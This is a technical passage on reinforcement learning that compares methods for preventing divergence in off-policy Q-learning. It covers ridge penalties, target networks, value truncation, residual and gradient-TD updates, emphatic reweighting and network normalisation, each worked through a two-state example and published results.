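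To see the cost, suppose that in the two-state example state 1 gives a reward of −8 and state 2 gives a reward of 2 at every step. The true values are then 10 and 20, so the correct weight w* is 10. A is still −0.2, which makes b equal to −0.2w*. The updates are stable if η is above 0.2, and they then converge to

w = −0.2w* / (η − 0.2)

| Penalty η | Weight at the fixed point | Estimates (true values 10 and 20) | Do the updates reach it? |
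|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w* | 10 and 20 | No |
| 0.1 | 2w* | 20 and 40 | No |
| 0.3 | −2w* | −20 and −40 | Yes |
| 1.2 | −0.2w* | −2 and −4 | Yes |

Every penalty that stabilises the learner gives the weight the wrong sign, so the estimates are worse than predicting zero. They also rank state 1 above state 2, so an agent choosing between them would pick the wrong one. A stronger penalty improves the estimates, but only by bringing them closer to zero.

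Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the penalty multiplies the correct weights along a direction with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + η). In regression all the eigenvalues are positive, so this factor lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty only shrinks the weights. With bootstrapping, A can have negative eigenvalues. If its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.01, a penalty of 0.1 gives factors of 0.91 and −0.11. The penalty does little harm in this case if the correct weights lie almost entirely along the direction with eigenvalue 1.

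### Counterexamples with a non-zero solution

Manek and Kolter (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, constructed a series of problems in which penalties fail. The main one has three states. From each, the next state is state 1 or state 2 with probability ¼ each, or state 3 with probability ½. The true values are 1, 2.2 and 1.05, and the discount is 0.99. A linear learner with two weights can represent these values to within 0.0001, so the features are almost perfect. The examples differ only in the share of updates that each state receives.

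Manek and Kolter call a learned model vacuous if, with any penalty or none, its error is at least as large as that of predicting zero. They found a distribution of updates that makes the model vacuous in the three-state process. The weights that give a lower error than predicting zero form a region around the best weights, with the origin on its boundary. As η increases from zero to infinity, the fixed point moves along a path that ends at the origin. In their example, the path approaches the origin from the side opposite the region and never enters the region.

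This example requires fine tuning. The features are so good that the fixed point without a penalty is nearly exact unless A is almost singular, with an eigenvalue very close to zero. In the family of distributions that Manek and Kolter use to introduce the process, one parameter p divides 56% of the updates between states 1 and 2. The model is vacuous only if p is within about 0.00001 of a critical value near 0.1026.

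Another of their examples, in which states 1 and 2 each receive 5% of the updates and state 3 receives 90%, is much less delicate. At η ≈ 0.0634 the matrix A + ηI becomes singular, and the error grows without limit as η approaches this value from either side. Solving the equations for several penalties gives the following estimates.

| Penalty η | State 1 (true value 1) | State 2 (true value 2.2) | State 3 (true value 1.05) |
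|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 1.30 | 2.49 | 1.28 |
| 0.06 | 26.5 | 33.2 | 21.8 |
| 0.1 | −2.68 | −2.77 | −2.07 |
| 1 | −0.14 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Manek and Kolter describe this as a penalty that causes divergence in a model that otherwise converges. That is true of methods that solve the linear equations directly, but step-by-step updates would diverge here even without a penalty, because A has an eigenvalue of −0.0634. They converge only when the penalty is above 0.0634, and the three estimates are then always negative, although the true values are positive. As in the two-state example, every penalty that stabilises the updates gives worse estimates than setting all the values to zero.

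The best penalty coefficient η also depends on the distribution of updates. Manek and Kolter give three distributions for which every η fails to do clearly better than predicting zero on at least one. This matters for Q-learning because the distribution in a replay buffer shifts as the policy changes, while the penalty usually stays fixed.

They also tested emphatic TD, which learns how to reweight its updates so that off-policy data act like on-policy data. Without a penalty, the method recovered the on-policy distribution and learned accurate values. A penalty on the model that produces the reweighting distorted the distribution, and at a strength of about 0.0002 the error in the values exploded. Adding a separate penalty to the value model never brought its error much below that of predicting zero.

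To test neural networks, Manek and Kolter expanded the process to nine states and trained 100 networks with three hidden units each. The penalty made the results vary less across random starts but increased the error. Under some distributions, the networks did worse than predicting zero, with or without the penalty. Under another, the error rose at a penalty of around 0.001 before it fell.

These examples prove that penalties are not reliable in general, but they provide little evidence of how often penalties fail in practice, because they evaluate a fixed policy under chosen distributions and even the largest network is tiny. The explosion doesn't depend on unusual numbers, though. Whenever A has a real negative eigenvalue, some penalty makes A + ηI singular, and slightly larger penalties usually give large errors of the wrong sign. Manek and Kolter still consider penalties a reasonable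 tool and recommend testing values of η over several orders of magnitude. Such a test should include the zero predictor as a control.

### Regularised Q-learning

The main support for penalties comes from convergence proofs. In *Regularized Q-learning*, Lim, Kim and Lee (2022) penalise the estimates at the sampled states and actions instead of penalising the weights directly. Their averaged update uses A + ηΦᵀDΦ, where a direct weight penalty would give A + ηI. This is equivalent to subtracting ηQ_w(s, a) from each TD error. They prove that Q-learning with this penalty and linear features that are non-negative and orthogonal converges with probability 1 if η is large enough and the step sizes shrink suitably. The proof does not require a target network or data from a policy close to the greedy one.

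The solution is the same as that of ordinary Q-learning with all rewards and the discount divided by 1 + η. Dividing the rewards alone would be harmless, but dividing the discount makes the agent short-sighted. With η = 2, the value used in the experiments, a discount of 0.99 becomes 0.33. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 2 at the next step should wait, but with a discount of 0.33 it values the later reward at only 0.66 and takes the 1.

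Lim and colleagues bound the distance between their solution and the optimal values. When the estimates are in a table, the largest error is at most

(η / (1 + η − γ)) × R_max / (1 − γ)

where R_max is a limit on the size of the rewards. For R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and η = 2, the bound is 99.5. Predicting zero can't be off by more than 100, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about accuracy. Their experiments are also uninformative on this point. They used the two-state example and a version of Baird's star, where all true values are zero.

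A third example is more favourable to the penalty. It has three states, and only the choice between two actions in state 1 matters. Without a penalty, the linear Q-learning equation has no solution. If the agent prefers action 1, the resulting estimates are higher for action 2, and vice versa, as in chattering. With η = 1.98 there is a unique solution, in which the estimates are about 0.14 for action 2 and close to 0 for action 1. The true values are about 20.6 and 17.6 respectively, so the estimates are far too low, but the agent picks the better action.

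*Regularized Q-Learning* (Lim and Lee, 2024), a later version of the work, again shows that a suitable penalty ensures convergence. However, a unique solution doesn't guarantee convergence. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example in which penalised Q-learning diverges from every starting point except the solution itself, although value iteration with the same penalty converges to that solution.

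Yang, Lim and Lee (2026), in *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning*, therefore combine a ridge penalty with a periodically updated target network. They prove convergence in finite time and give counterexamples in which learning fails if either part is missing. If the absolute features of each state-action pair add up to at most 1, any η above 2 is sufficient for convergence. A penalty that strong shrinks the weights of even an ordinary regression to less than a third of their unpenalised size. In the two-state example with rewards of −8 and 2, halving the features to ½ and 1 meets the condition on the features. At η = 2 the estimates are then −0.26 and −0.51, while the true values are 10 and 20. Convergence does not always require η above 2, so a much smaller penalty may be enough in other problems.

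### A ridge penalty with a target network

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) had already combined a weight penalty with a target network updated by soft averaging. It also used two projections, which shorten the weights if they leave a large ball around the origin. In the proof, the slow target network turns the inner problem into ridge regression, and the penalty keeps its solution from changing too fast when the targets change.

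For a fixed policy, the method converges to (A + ηI)⁻¹b, provided that the features are small enough relative to √η. For Q-learning, it converges to the corresponding solution for the greedy policy, which is the only such solution inside the ball. The policy that collects the data can change with the estimates and be very different from the greedy one. Zhang and colleagues bound the error for the fixed policy but do not bound the distance from the optimal Q-values.

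The error bound is very loose. Part of it is proportional to η/d^2.5, where d is the smallest share of updates that any state-action pair receives. If that share is 1%, dividing by d^2.5 multiplies that part by 100,000. For the three-state process, Manek and Kolter print a bound of 52,000 and report it as about 2,000 times the size of the true values, but it is closer to 20,000 times. In the two-state example, the conditions require η above 2, and even with the best settings the bound is about 15 times the error of predicting zero.

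Zhang and colleagues computed the penalised solution for a two-state problem in which the error explodes when one state receives about 71% of the updates. A penalty of 0.01 left a similar spike, while penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 removed it. On Baird's problem, the methods with a target network converged even without a penalty (η = 0), while the standard methods diverged even with a mild one. The target network therefore stabilised learning there, although the proof requires both the target network and the penalty. Zhang and colleagues do not determine how small the penalty can be in general.

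### Capping the bootstrapped value

Truncation limits the next-state estimate before the program puts it into the target. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the program replaces any estimate outside ±1/(1 − γ) with the nearest limit. Unlike clipping the TD error, truncation leaves the reward intact, so a reward of 100 still counts in full, as long as the limits allow for rewards of that size.

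Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, prove that truncation and a periodically copied target network together keep linear Q-learning bounded. The data can come from any fixed policy that tries every action and keeps returning to every state. After T copies, the expected largest error is at most

γᵀ × initial error + inner-loop error + E/(1 − γ)

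In the first term, T is an exponent. The inner-loop error shrinks with smaller steps and longer periods. E is the largest error the features can cause in one round of exact value iteration, starting from any estimates the features can represent within the limits. With a table of values, E is zero and the method finds the optimal Q-values. A learner with a ridge penalty generally doesn't, a difference that Chen and colleagues stress. If all state-action pairs in a table are updated equally often, a ridge penalty divides the discount by 1 + ηN, where N is the number of pairs. With 100 pairs and η = 0.01, a discount of 0.99 becomes 0.495.

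With function approximation, the last term can make the bound too loose to be useful. For γ = 0.99 this term is 100E, while true values are at most 100, so the bound is better than predicting zero only if E is below 1. The theorem also bounds the error without proving that the estimates converge. Chen and colleagues show that the truncated equation has at least one solution, but they don't know whether it is unique.

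In the two-state example with rewards of −8 and 2, the limits are ±80. A learner that fits each set of frozen targets fully ends at w = −44 if it starts at w = 0, and at w = 42.4 if it starts slightly above 10. The estimates are bounded, but they depend on the limits and the starting point, and both are much less accurate than w = 0. E is 36, so the theorem's bound on the error is 360. The features can represent the true values exactly, but E also covers estimates near the limits, where one round of value iteration produces targets that the features fit badly.

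Truncation works better in Chen and colleagues' own example, which has two states and two actions. A single weight θ gives the four estimates θ, 2θ, 2θ and 4θ. With a target network alone, θ grows without limit when the discount factor γ is above 5/6. With truncation, it converges and the greedy policy is optimal. But any positive θ gives that policy, even an untrained one, so the example is better evidence of stability than of learning. The truncated estimates are still more accurate than zero. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards rescaled to at most 1, they settle at about 3.1, 6.1, 6.1 and 10, and the true values are 8.8, 9.5, 9.05 and 10.

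### Lower bounds from recorded experience

A cap of 1/(1 − γ) depends only on the size of the rewards and the discount, so it is the same for every state. The replay buffer can provide tighter bounds that differ between states. Hoppe and Toussaint (2020), in *QGraph-Bounded Q-Learning*, treat the stored transitions as a graph, with states as nodes and actions as links. They remove paths that simply stop because the recording ended, and compute the exact Q-values of the rest as if no other actions existed. If the environment is deterministic, the agent can always repeat what it has recorded, and actions it hasn't tried can only add better options. The computed values are therefore lower bounds on the optimal ones, and the program uses them in the target:

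target = max(lower bound, r + γ × estimate at the next state)

This limit adds to the learning signal, because it carries real rewards backwards along whole recorded paths without relying on the network's estimates. In the two-state example with rewards, the graph has the step from state 1 to state 2 and the loop at state 2, and its exact values are 10 and 20. A learner that starts at w = 0 with α = 0.1 now rises to the correct weight of 10. But if it starts above 10, the ordinary targets exceed the lower bounds and w still grows without limit. The program would also need an upper limit, because lower bounds stop only downward errors.

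Hoppe and Toussaint tested the method on a simulated robot inserting a peg into a hole, using an actor-critic agent without a target network. The bounds sped up learning at all three combinations of learning rates they compared, with the largest gains where the original agent did poorly. They also made the Q-values more consistent across ten random seeds. The bounded agent did as well with 1,000 stored transitions as the original agent did with unlimited memory, which held about 30,000 by the end. The bounds improved the agent's returns as well as keeping the values small.

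General limits based on the known range of rewards made no significant difference in the same task. Limits based on the lowest and highest rewards observed so far harmed learning, because they could exclude the true values. A wrong limit is especially harmful early in training, when the agent may not have received the best rewards yet.

In many problems, some recorded paths never reach a loop or an ending. For these, Hoppe and Toussaint suggest adding an imaginary action that leaves the agent where it is, such as moving by zero centimetres. The lower bound is then the value of following the recorded path to its last state and standing still there forever. This improved their results slightly, and it doesn't make the agent passive, because the agent still chooses another action if its estimate is higher.

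Random outcomes invalidate the bounds. Suppose an action leads to a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.01. After one win, the graph represents the payment as repeatable, and with γ = 0.99 it assigns the preceding action a lower bound of 99, although that action is worth 0.99 on average. Further losses don't lower the bound while the winning transition remains in the graph. In the peg task, adding random noise to the movements made all agents perform worse, but the bounded agent kept its advantage. The noise only displaced the peg, so the test is weak evidence about environments with rare, large payoffs.

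## Correcting the direction of the update

At state 1 of the two-state example, Q-learning raises w, although an update that accounted for the target's dependence on w would lower it. Several methods therefore change the update's direction, so that a step of ordinary size leads towards a stable solution without capping or penalising the values. Most of them learn more slowly as a result.

### The residual gradient

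Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, treated the squared TD error as an ordinary loss and followed its full gradient. The weights affect both the estimate and the target, so the update has two parts:

w ← w + αδ[∇Q_w(s, a) − γ∇Q_w(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action with the highest estimate in s′. The first part is the usual semi-gradient update. The second part moves the estimate at s′ in the opposite direction, so when the TD error is positive, the estimate at s rises and the target falls toward it.

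At w = 10, the TD error at state 1 is 8 and the bracket is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so with α = 0.1, w falls by 0.64. At state 2 the error is −2 and the bracket is 0.2, so w falls by another 0.04. On average, each update multiplies w by 1 − 0.34α, which halves the error in about 20 updates, while Q-learning doubles it in 35. If the two states give rewards of −8 and 2, the residual gradient converges to the correct weight of 10. Every ridge penalty strong enough to stabilise Q-learning gave the weight the wrong sign.

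*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that residual gradients converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with neural networks and off-policy data. Baird also proposed mixing the two kinds of update. In the two-state example, w converges if the residual gradient makes up more than 37% of the mixture.

### The double-sampling problem

In a random environment, minimising the squared TD error gives the wrong values. Suppose state X leads to Y or Z with equal probability. Y ends the episode with a reward of 1, and Z ends it with 0. Without discounting, the true values are ½ for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z. With these values, the TD error at X is always ½ or −½, although it averages zero. The learner can reduce its loss by moving the estimates for Y and Z closer together, and it settles at ¾ and ¼. An agent choosing elsewhere between entering Y and a certain reward of 0.8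 would then wrongly take the 0.8.

The average of δ² equals the square of the average δ plus the variance of δ. Only the first term measures an error in the values. That term's gradient is proportional to the average of δ times the average of ∇δ. A single transition can't provide an unbiased estimate of this product because both factors depend on the same random s′. The learner needs two independent next states for the same state and action. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply them, but recorded experience seldom does.

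Even with a second sample, the weights that minimise the Bellman error (the squared average TD error) generally differ from the fixed point of Q-learning's semi-gradient update if the approximator can't represent the true values. *Online Off-policy Prediction* (Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) describes the Bellman-error solution as sometimes less desirable.

### Slow learning despite a small loss

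*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) shows that the residual gradient can learn badly even in a deterministic environment with a table of values. Suppose all estimates are zero, γ is 0.99, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for moving from s to s′. Repeated Q-learning updates on this transition raise the estimate at s to 1 and leave the estimate at s′ at zero. The residual gradient moves the two estimates to about 0.5 and −0.5, which brings the TD error to zero but hardly changes their sum.

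The estimate that fell is for the action that looked best in s′, so the agent may now avoid that action. In one of Wang and Ueda's tasks, the agent can move right for a reward of 2 or end the episode with a reward of −1. With initial estimates of zero and no random actions, Q-learning solved the task. The residual gradient never found the best policy, because some estimates for moving right dropped below −1 and the agent chose to end the episode.

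The shape of the loss causes further delay. In a chain of N states, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the loss's curvature grows with N², so the residual gradient needs time proportional to N². Q-learning passes the reward back one state at a time and needs time proportional to N. For a long cycle of states, the ratio is ((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))², or about 40,000 for γ = 0.99. In a grid with a cliff along one side, Wang and Ueda doubled the width and the planning horizon. Learning took roughly four times as long with Q-learning and eight times as long with the residual gradient. (The larger grid has twice as many state-action pairs to sample, which accounts for a factor of two in both cases.)

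On the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, a deep network trained with the residual gradient hardly learned, although its loss was much smaller than DQN's. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* reports better results on simulated robots. Simply adding a target network to residual methods did not generally help, but a version that used delayed copies for both the current and the next estimate clearly outperformed the standard actor-critic method it was based on.

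### A DQN whose loss cannot rise

Wang and Ueda's own method, convergent DQN (C-DQN), computes two squared errors for each transition. The first uses the target network to compute the target, as in DQN, and the second uses the current network, as in the residual gradient method. C-DQN trains on the larger error. Copying the current network into the target network makes the first error equal to the second and leaves the second unchanged. The loss was already at least as large as the second error, so copying can't raise it. On a fixed data set, the loss therefore never rises as long as the training between copies reduces it.

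This guarantee doesn't ensure that the values improve. Suppose both networks in the two-state example start at w = 10. The squared errors are 64 at state 1 and 4 at state 2, for a total of 68. Lowering w to 9 raises the total to 84.24, because the estimate at state 1 moves away from its frozen target. Raising w to 11 raises it to 93.44, because the current network's TD error grows. The minimum is at 10, so if a program fully minimises the loss between copies, the weight never moves, and C-DQN is stable only because it has stopped learning. The same happens from any other starting point.

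Larger networks can probably reduce both errors at once more often, and C-DQN did learn on Atari, performing about as well as DQN on Pong and Space Invaders. Wang and Ueda then discarded half of the transitions at random, so that the learner often bootstrapped on states it could not update, and replaced the Huber loss with the squared error. With these changes, DQN diverged on Space Invaders, while C-DQN learned only slightly more slowly. DQN also diverged when new transitions overwrote random ones in the replay buffer instead of the oldest.

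C-DQN also allowed discounts as high as 0.9998, which helped in Skiing, Private Eye and Venture, where rewards can come long after the actions that earn them. All the DQN agents in that comparison were seriously unstable. But when transitions are random, C-DQN has the same bias as the residual gradient, because avoiding that bias requires two next states and C-DQN has only one.

### Gradient-TD and the projected Bellman error

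For linear features, gradient-TD methods avoid the double-sampling problem and keep the fixed point of the semi-gradient update. Let φ be the features of the current state and action, and φ′ those of s′ and its best-looking action. The averaged semi-gradient update, b − Aw, is the average of δφ. It is zero at the fixed point, so its size can serve as a loss. The projected Bellman error is

(b − Aw)ᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw)

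where C = ΦᵀDΦ is the average of φφᵀ. This measures only the part of the TD errors that the features can express. Half its gradient, with the sign reversed, is

AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aw)

The matrix AᵀC⁻¹A now replaces A. It is positive definite whenever A is invertible, so for a fixed policy the averaged updates converge if the step size is small enough, whatever the signs of A's eigenvalues.

In the two-state example, A is −0.2 and C is 2.5, so the new matrix is 0.04/2.5 = 0.016. With α = 0.1, each update removes 0.16% of the error, and halving it takes about 433 updates. With a single weight, the averaged update could take much larger steps to compensate, but with several weights, the largest eigenvalue limits the step size and the gap between fast and slow directions widens. If A is symmetric with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.01, and C is the identity, the ratio of the eigenvalues rises from 1,000 in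 A to a million in the new matrix.

The gradient is again a product of averages, which one transition can't estimate without bias. Gradient-TD methods therefore keep a second set of weights, h, as an estimate of C⁻¹(b − Aw). This is the solution of a regression that predicts the TD error from the features, and the program can learn it from single transitions:

h ← h + α_h(δ − hᵀφ)φ

Here α_h is a second step size. The main weights can then follow either of two updates:

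- GTD2: w ← w + α(hᵀφ)(φ − γφ′)
- TDC: w ← w + α[δφ − γ(hᵀφ)φ′]

GTD2 is the residual-gradient update with the sampled TD error, δ, replaced by a prediction, hᵀφ. The prediction comes from earlier transitions, so it doesn't depend on the current random s′. TDC (TD with corrections) puts δ back in the first term, where it has the same average effect as hᵀφ once h has settled. This makes the first term the ordinary Q-learning update and the second a correction to it.

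At w = 10, h settles at 0.8. With α = 0.1, GTD2 then lowers w by 0.064 at state 1 and raises it by 0.032 at state 2. TDC raises w by 0.656 at state 1 and lowers it by 0.688 at state 2. Both methods lower w by 0.016 per update on average, but TDC's individual updates are more than 40 times that size and nearly cancel out. If one state comes up more often for a while, w can move a long way in the wrong direction.

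The second step size, α_h, is also hard to choose. If h starts at zero, GTD2 can't change w until h has changed, while TDC starts out as plain Q-learning and stays close to it if h learns slowly. In the two-state example, TDC with small step sizes converges only if α_h is above 0.08α.

Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections*, varied the ratio of α_h to α on several small prediction problems. TDC almost always did best with the smallest ratio, which nearly switches off the correction. On Baird's star, however, it needed a ratio of at least 1, so the settings that worked best on the other problems gave up the protection against divergence that is the reason for using TDC.

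### Penalising only the second weights

Ghiassian and colleagues' own method, TDRC (TD with regularised corrections), uses one step size for both sets of weights and adds a penalty to h:

h ← h + α[(δ − hᵀφ)φ − βh]

With β = 0, the method is TDC. With a very large β, h stays near zero and the method is close to ordinary semi-gradient learning. The penalty on h reduces the noise in the correction and changes the path w takes to the solution. Unlike a ridge penalty on w, it does not move the solution, because at the fixed point the average of δφ is zero, so the correct h is also zero.

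The penalty can still be too strong. When A is not positive definite, Ghiassian and colleagues' convergence theorem sets an upper limit on β, which is 0.2 in the two-state example. With their default β of 1, w diverges in that example. The table gives the number of updates each method needs to halve or double w at α = 0.1, with h fully fitted throughout.

| Method | Equal updates to both states | All updates at state 2 |
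|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Doubles in 35 | Halves in 17 |
| Residual gradient | Halves in 20 | Halves in 173 |
| GTD2 or TDC | Halves in 433 | Halves in 173 |
| TDRC, β = 0.1 | Halves in about 900 | Halves in 142 |
| TDRC, β = 1 | Doubles in 152 | Halves in 62 |

When all updates are at state 2, Q-learning is stable and about ten times as fast as the residual gradient or GTD2. TDRC with β = 1 recovers much of that speed, but it loses the guarantee when the updates are split equally.

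In Ghiassian and colleagues' experiments, a β of 1 worked well on all the prediction problems, including Baird's star, where semi-gradient learning diverged. They also adapted the method to control with QRC, which is Q-learning with TDRC's correction. QC is the version without the penalty. With a neural network, an extra set of outputs predicts the TD error for each action, and training these outputs doesn't alter the shared layers.

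The results in control depended on the task. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, QC with linear features failed to learn a reasonable policy because its corrections grew rapidly, while QRC matched Q-learning. With neural networks, QRC was again close to Q-learning on Mountain Car and on a pole-balancing task. It outperformed Q-learning on Mountain Car with ten replay updates per step, which makes the data more off-policy.

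In Breakout and Space Invaders, two small Atari-like games from the MinAtar collection, QC clearly beat Q-learning, and QRC with β = 1 scored between the two. Smaller values of β gave the best scores. These results are the most direct evidence that the corrections can improve learning as well as prevent divergence. However, the agents had no target networks, so the Q-learning baseline was less stable than a standard DQN.

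### Emphatic reweighting and its variance

Emphatic TD keeps the semi-gradient update and needs only one set of weights. It changes how much each update counts, and with it the matrix A. States on which the learner often bootstraps receive more weight, so that the estimates used in targets also get corrected. For a fixed target policy, the program multiplies the update at time t by ρ_t F_t, where

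F_t = 1 + γρ_{t−1}F_{t−1}

and ρ is the action's importance-sampling weight.

In Sutton and colleagues' version of the two-state example, the agent moves at random while learning the value of always going right, so ρ is 2 after a move to the right and 0 after a move to the left. On average, state 2 receives 95% of the total weight. A becomes 3.4, or 0.34 after dividing by the average F of 10. With the same overall weight, the averaged updates therefore converge about as fast as the residual gradient's.

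Individual updates vary widely. After ten moves to the right in a row, which happens once in 1,024 sequences of ten moves, F is about 802. With α = 0.1, an eleventh move to the right then changes w to −63w. The variance of F is infinite here because γ² times the average of ρ² is 1.62, which is greater than 1, so the average of F² grows at every step.

Ghiassian and colleagues explain in their 2018 survey that emphatic TD was itself a way of reducing variance, since correcting for the agent's whole history from the start of an episode is even noisier. In their paper on TDRC, Ghiassian and colleagues still consider its variance a practical obstacle. Manek and Kolter showed in experiments that a penalty meant to control the reweighting can also make the value error explode.

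### Gradient corrections with networks and traces

Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, extend gradient-TD to multi-step returns with neural networks. They start from an identity that replaces a square with a maximum:

x² = max over h of (2xh − h²)

For x = 3, the maximum is 9, at h = 3. If x is the average TD error in a state, the right-hand side contains that average only once, unsquared, so one sampled next state is enough. A second network supplies h for each state. The resulting loss is essentially the Bellman error if this network can represent any function, and the projected Bellman error if it is limited to weighted sums of the features in the linear case.

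Elelimy and colleagues use this loss in two agents. One of them, Gradient PPO, uses it to replace PPO's value learning. Gradient PPO clearly outperformed PPO on two of four simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and performed about as well on the other two. It ran as many steps per second as PPO. But its settings came from a search on these tasks, while PPO kept its usual defaults. And because PPO learns from nearly on-policy data, the result is weak evidence about the deadly triad.

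The second agent, QRC(λ), is closer to Q-learning. It is a streaming method that combines TDRC's correction with eligibility traces, which it resets after a non-greedy action, as Watkins's Q(λ) does. With plain gradient descent and one setting for all five MinAtar games, it outperformed both Watkins's Q(λ) and Stream Q(λ) in every game over 30 random seeds. However, Elelimy and colleagues tuned that setting on the same games, while they took Stream Q(λ)'s settings from its original paper. They also used the first version of Stream Q(λ), which predates the 2026 revision with a new optimiser.

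In both agents, the version with corrections and a penalty did best, although the penalty mattered less in QRC(λ). Nobody has yet proved that the TDC update converges with nonlinear networks. GTD2 follows the gradient more directly and has better theoretical support, but it performed worse. Step sizes for deep learning with traces are still a separate research topic, as in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

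### Why semi-gradient learning remains the default

The first large test of gradient-TD on Atari gave discouraging results. Defazio and Graepel compared GQ(λ), a gradient-TD method for Q-values with traces, with other linear learners. It diverged in about 70% of runs, compared with 40% for Q-learning, and among the runs that didn't diverge it scored higher than Q-learning in only 8 of 45 games. They had left out a projection step that keeps the weights within a bounded region. The convergence proof requires this step, although GQ(λ)'s inventors had suggested that it was unnecessary in practice. Defazio and Graepel think this omission was the likely cause, perhaps together with sensitivity to the step sizes. The result doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows that GQ(λ) can diverge often when the proof's conditions aren't met.

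According to the 2018 survey, nobody had yet demonstrated gradient-TD successfully on Atari or any other large problem. Linear gradient-TD also needs about twice the computation and memory of semi-gradient learning, and usually a second step size. Many practitioners saw no reason to take on these extra requirements, because target networks and replay of fairly recent data kept most semi-gradient learners from diverging.

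Slow learning may be the more basic obstacle. Wang and Ueda observe that most successful gradient-TD methods have a setting that can turn them back into ordinary TD learning, and that they typically perform better the closer they get to ordinary TD without diverging. TDC fits this pattern, since it works best with a tiny second step size. The MinAtar results are an exception, since QC beat Q-learning there with no penalty on its corrections.

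Recent work has weakened the practical objections to gradient corrections. TDRC needs only one step size, Gradient PPO runs as fast as PPO, and QRC(λ) learns well without the special optimiser its streaming competitor uses. These results justify trying gradient corrections where semi-gradient learning is most likely to fail, such as with incomplete data or without a target network, but not yet replacing DQN in general. Elelimy and colleagues tested QRC(λ) only on small games and against other streaming agents. C-DQN has results on full Atari games, but it still uses a target network and trains mainly on DQN's semi-gradient loss.

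## Normalising the network so that larger updates are safe

Most gradient corrections make learning more stable but slower. Normalisation keeps the semi-gradient update and changes the network instead, so that an update at one state does less damage to the estimates at others. Several recent agents use it to learn without a target network, or to make many updates per environment step.

### How one update spreads

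A small update at one state-action pair, with step size α and TD error δ, changes the estimate for any pair by about αδk, where the kernel k is the inner product of the two pairs' gradients. The kernel is large if the same weights raise both estimates. In a table, it is 1 for a pair with itself and 0 for two different pairs.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, use the kernel to write the averaged update in terms of the Q-values themselves:

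Q ← Q + αKD(T − Q)

The matrix K holds the kernel value between each two state-action pairs, D holds the share of updates each pair receives, and T holds the targets. Function approximation enters through K, off-policy data through D, and bootstrapping through T.

In the two-state example the gradients are 1 and 2, so the kernel is 1 for state 1 with itself and 2 for state 1 with state 2. An update at state 1 changes the estimate at state 2 twice as much as the estimate at state 1, so the target moves further than the estimate even after discounting. A small update at a state-action pair reduces the TD error there only if the pair's kernel with itself is larger than γ times its kernel with the successor.

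Updates at the successor state can correct the error, but the data may not contain the action on which the learner bootstraps. Achiam and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which the network generalises to the missing actions and slightly raises their estimates. Bootstrapping passes the increase to earlier states, and training on those states raises the missing actions' estimates again. A network that generalised less would leave these estimates near their initial values, which are wrong but don't grow.

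Achiam and colleagues prove that linear Q-learning converges if the kernel K between different state-action pairs is small enough. With equal updates to all pairs and γ = 0.99, the off-diagonal entries in each row of K may add up to only about 0.5% of the diagonal entry, a condition they call extremely restrictive. A network that met it would learn almost nothing about one state from another, although this generalisation is the reason for using a network.

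PreQN cancels the spread within each batch. It solves KZ = δ for the transitions in the batch and uses Z in place of the TD errors, so that each estimate moves towards its own target, roughly as it would in a table. It then shortens the step until the changes in the estimates point in nearly the same direction as the TD errors. In the two-state example, no step length passes this test, because the single weight always changes the two estimates in the ratio 1 to 2, while the errors are 8 and −2. The cosine between the two directions is always 0.22, so the weight stays at 10.

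PreQN learned on five simulated robots without a target network. Overall, it compared well with TD3 and soft actor-critic, though it was worse on some tasks and ran more than 50% slower than soft actor-critic. It worked best with sine activations, which gave a kernel closer to a table's. With the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it sometimes diverged, and the lower learning rate that prevented this also reduced performance. Less interference between states doesn't guarantee a better agent, however. TD3 generally performed worse with sine units than with ReLU, even though its updates moved the estimates more directly towards their targets, but Achiam and colleagues hadn't retuned it.

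### Features that grow alike

The last layer of a Q-network multiplies the previous layer's outputs, the features φ(s, a), by a set of weights. For these weights, the kernel between two state-action pairs is the dot product of their features. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found in *DR3* that training can make this dot product grow for consecutive pairs, an effect they call feature co-adaptation.

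Networks were trained on a fixed 1% sample of the data from DQN agents on two Atari games. With Q-learning, the dot products kept growing after the average Q-value had levelled off. They stayed low when the network learned the actual returns by regression or bootstrapped on the next recorded action. They grew when the targets used actions missing from the sample, even if those actions came from the policy that had produced the data.

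Kumar and colleagues trace this to noise in the updates. A network with far more weights than data points can fit the same targets in many ways, and the noise moves it between them. In the simplest version of their model, it settles where this sum is low:

Σ [‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)]

The first term also arises in ordinary regression and favours small gradients. The second favours gradients that align a state-action pair with its successor. If the successor is also in the data, its own first term limits this alignment, but a successor whose action is not in the data has no such term.

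They also prove that linear TD learning fails to converge if the sum of the dot products φ · φ′ is at least 1/γ times the sum of φ · φ. In the two-state example, the first sum is 2 + 4 = 6 and the second is 1 + 4 = 5, so the condition holds when γ is at least 5/6, the same threshold as before.

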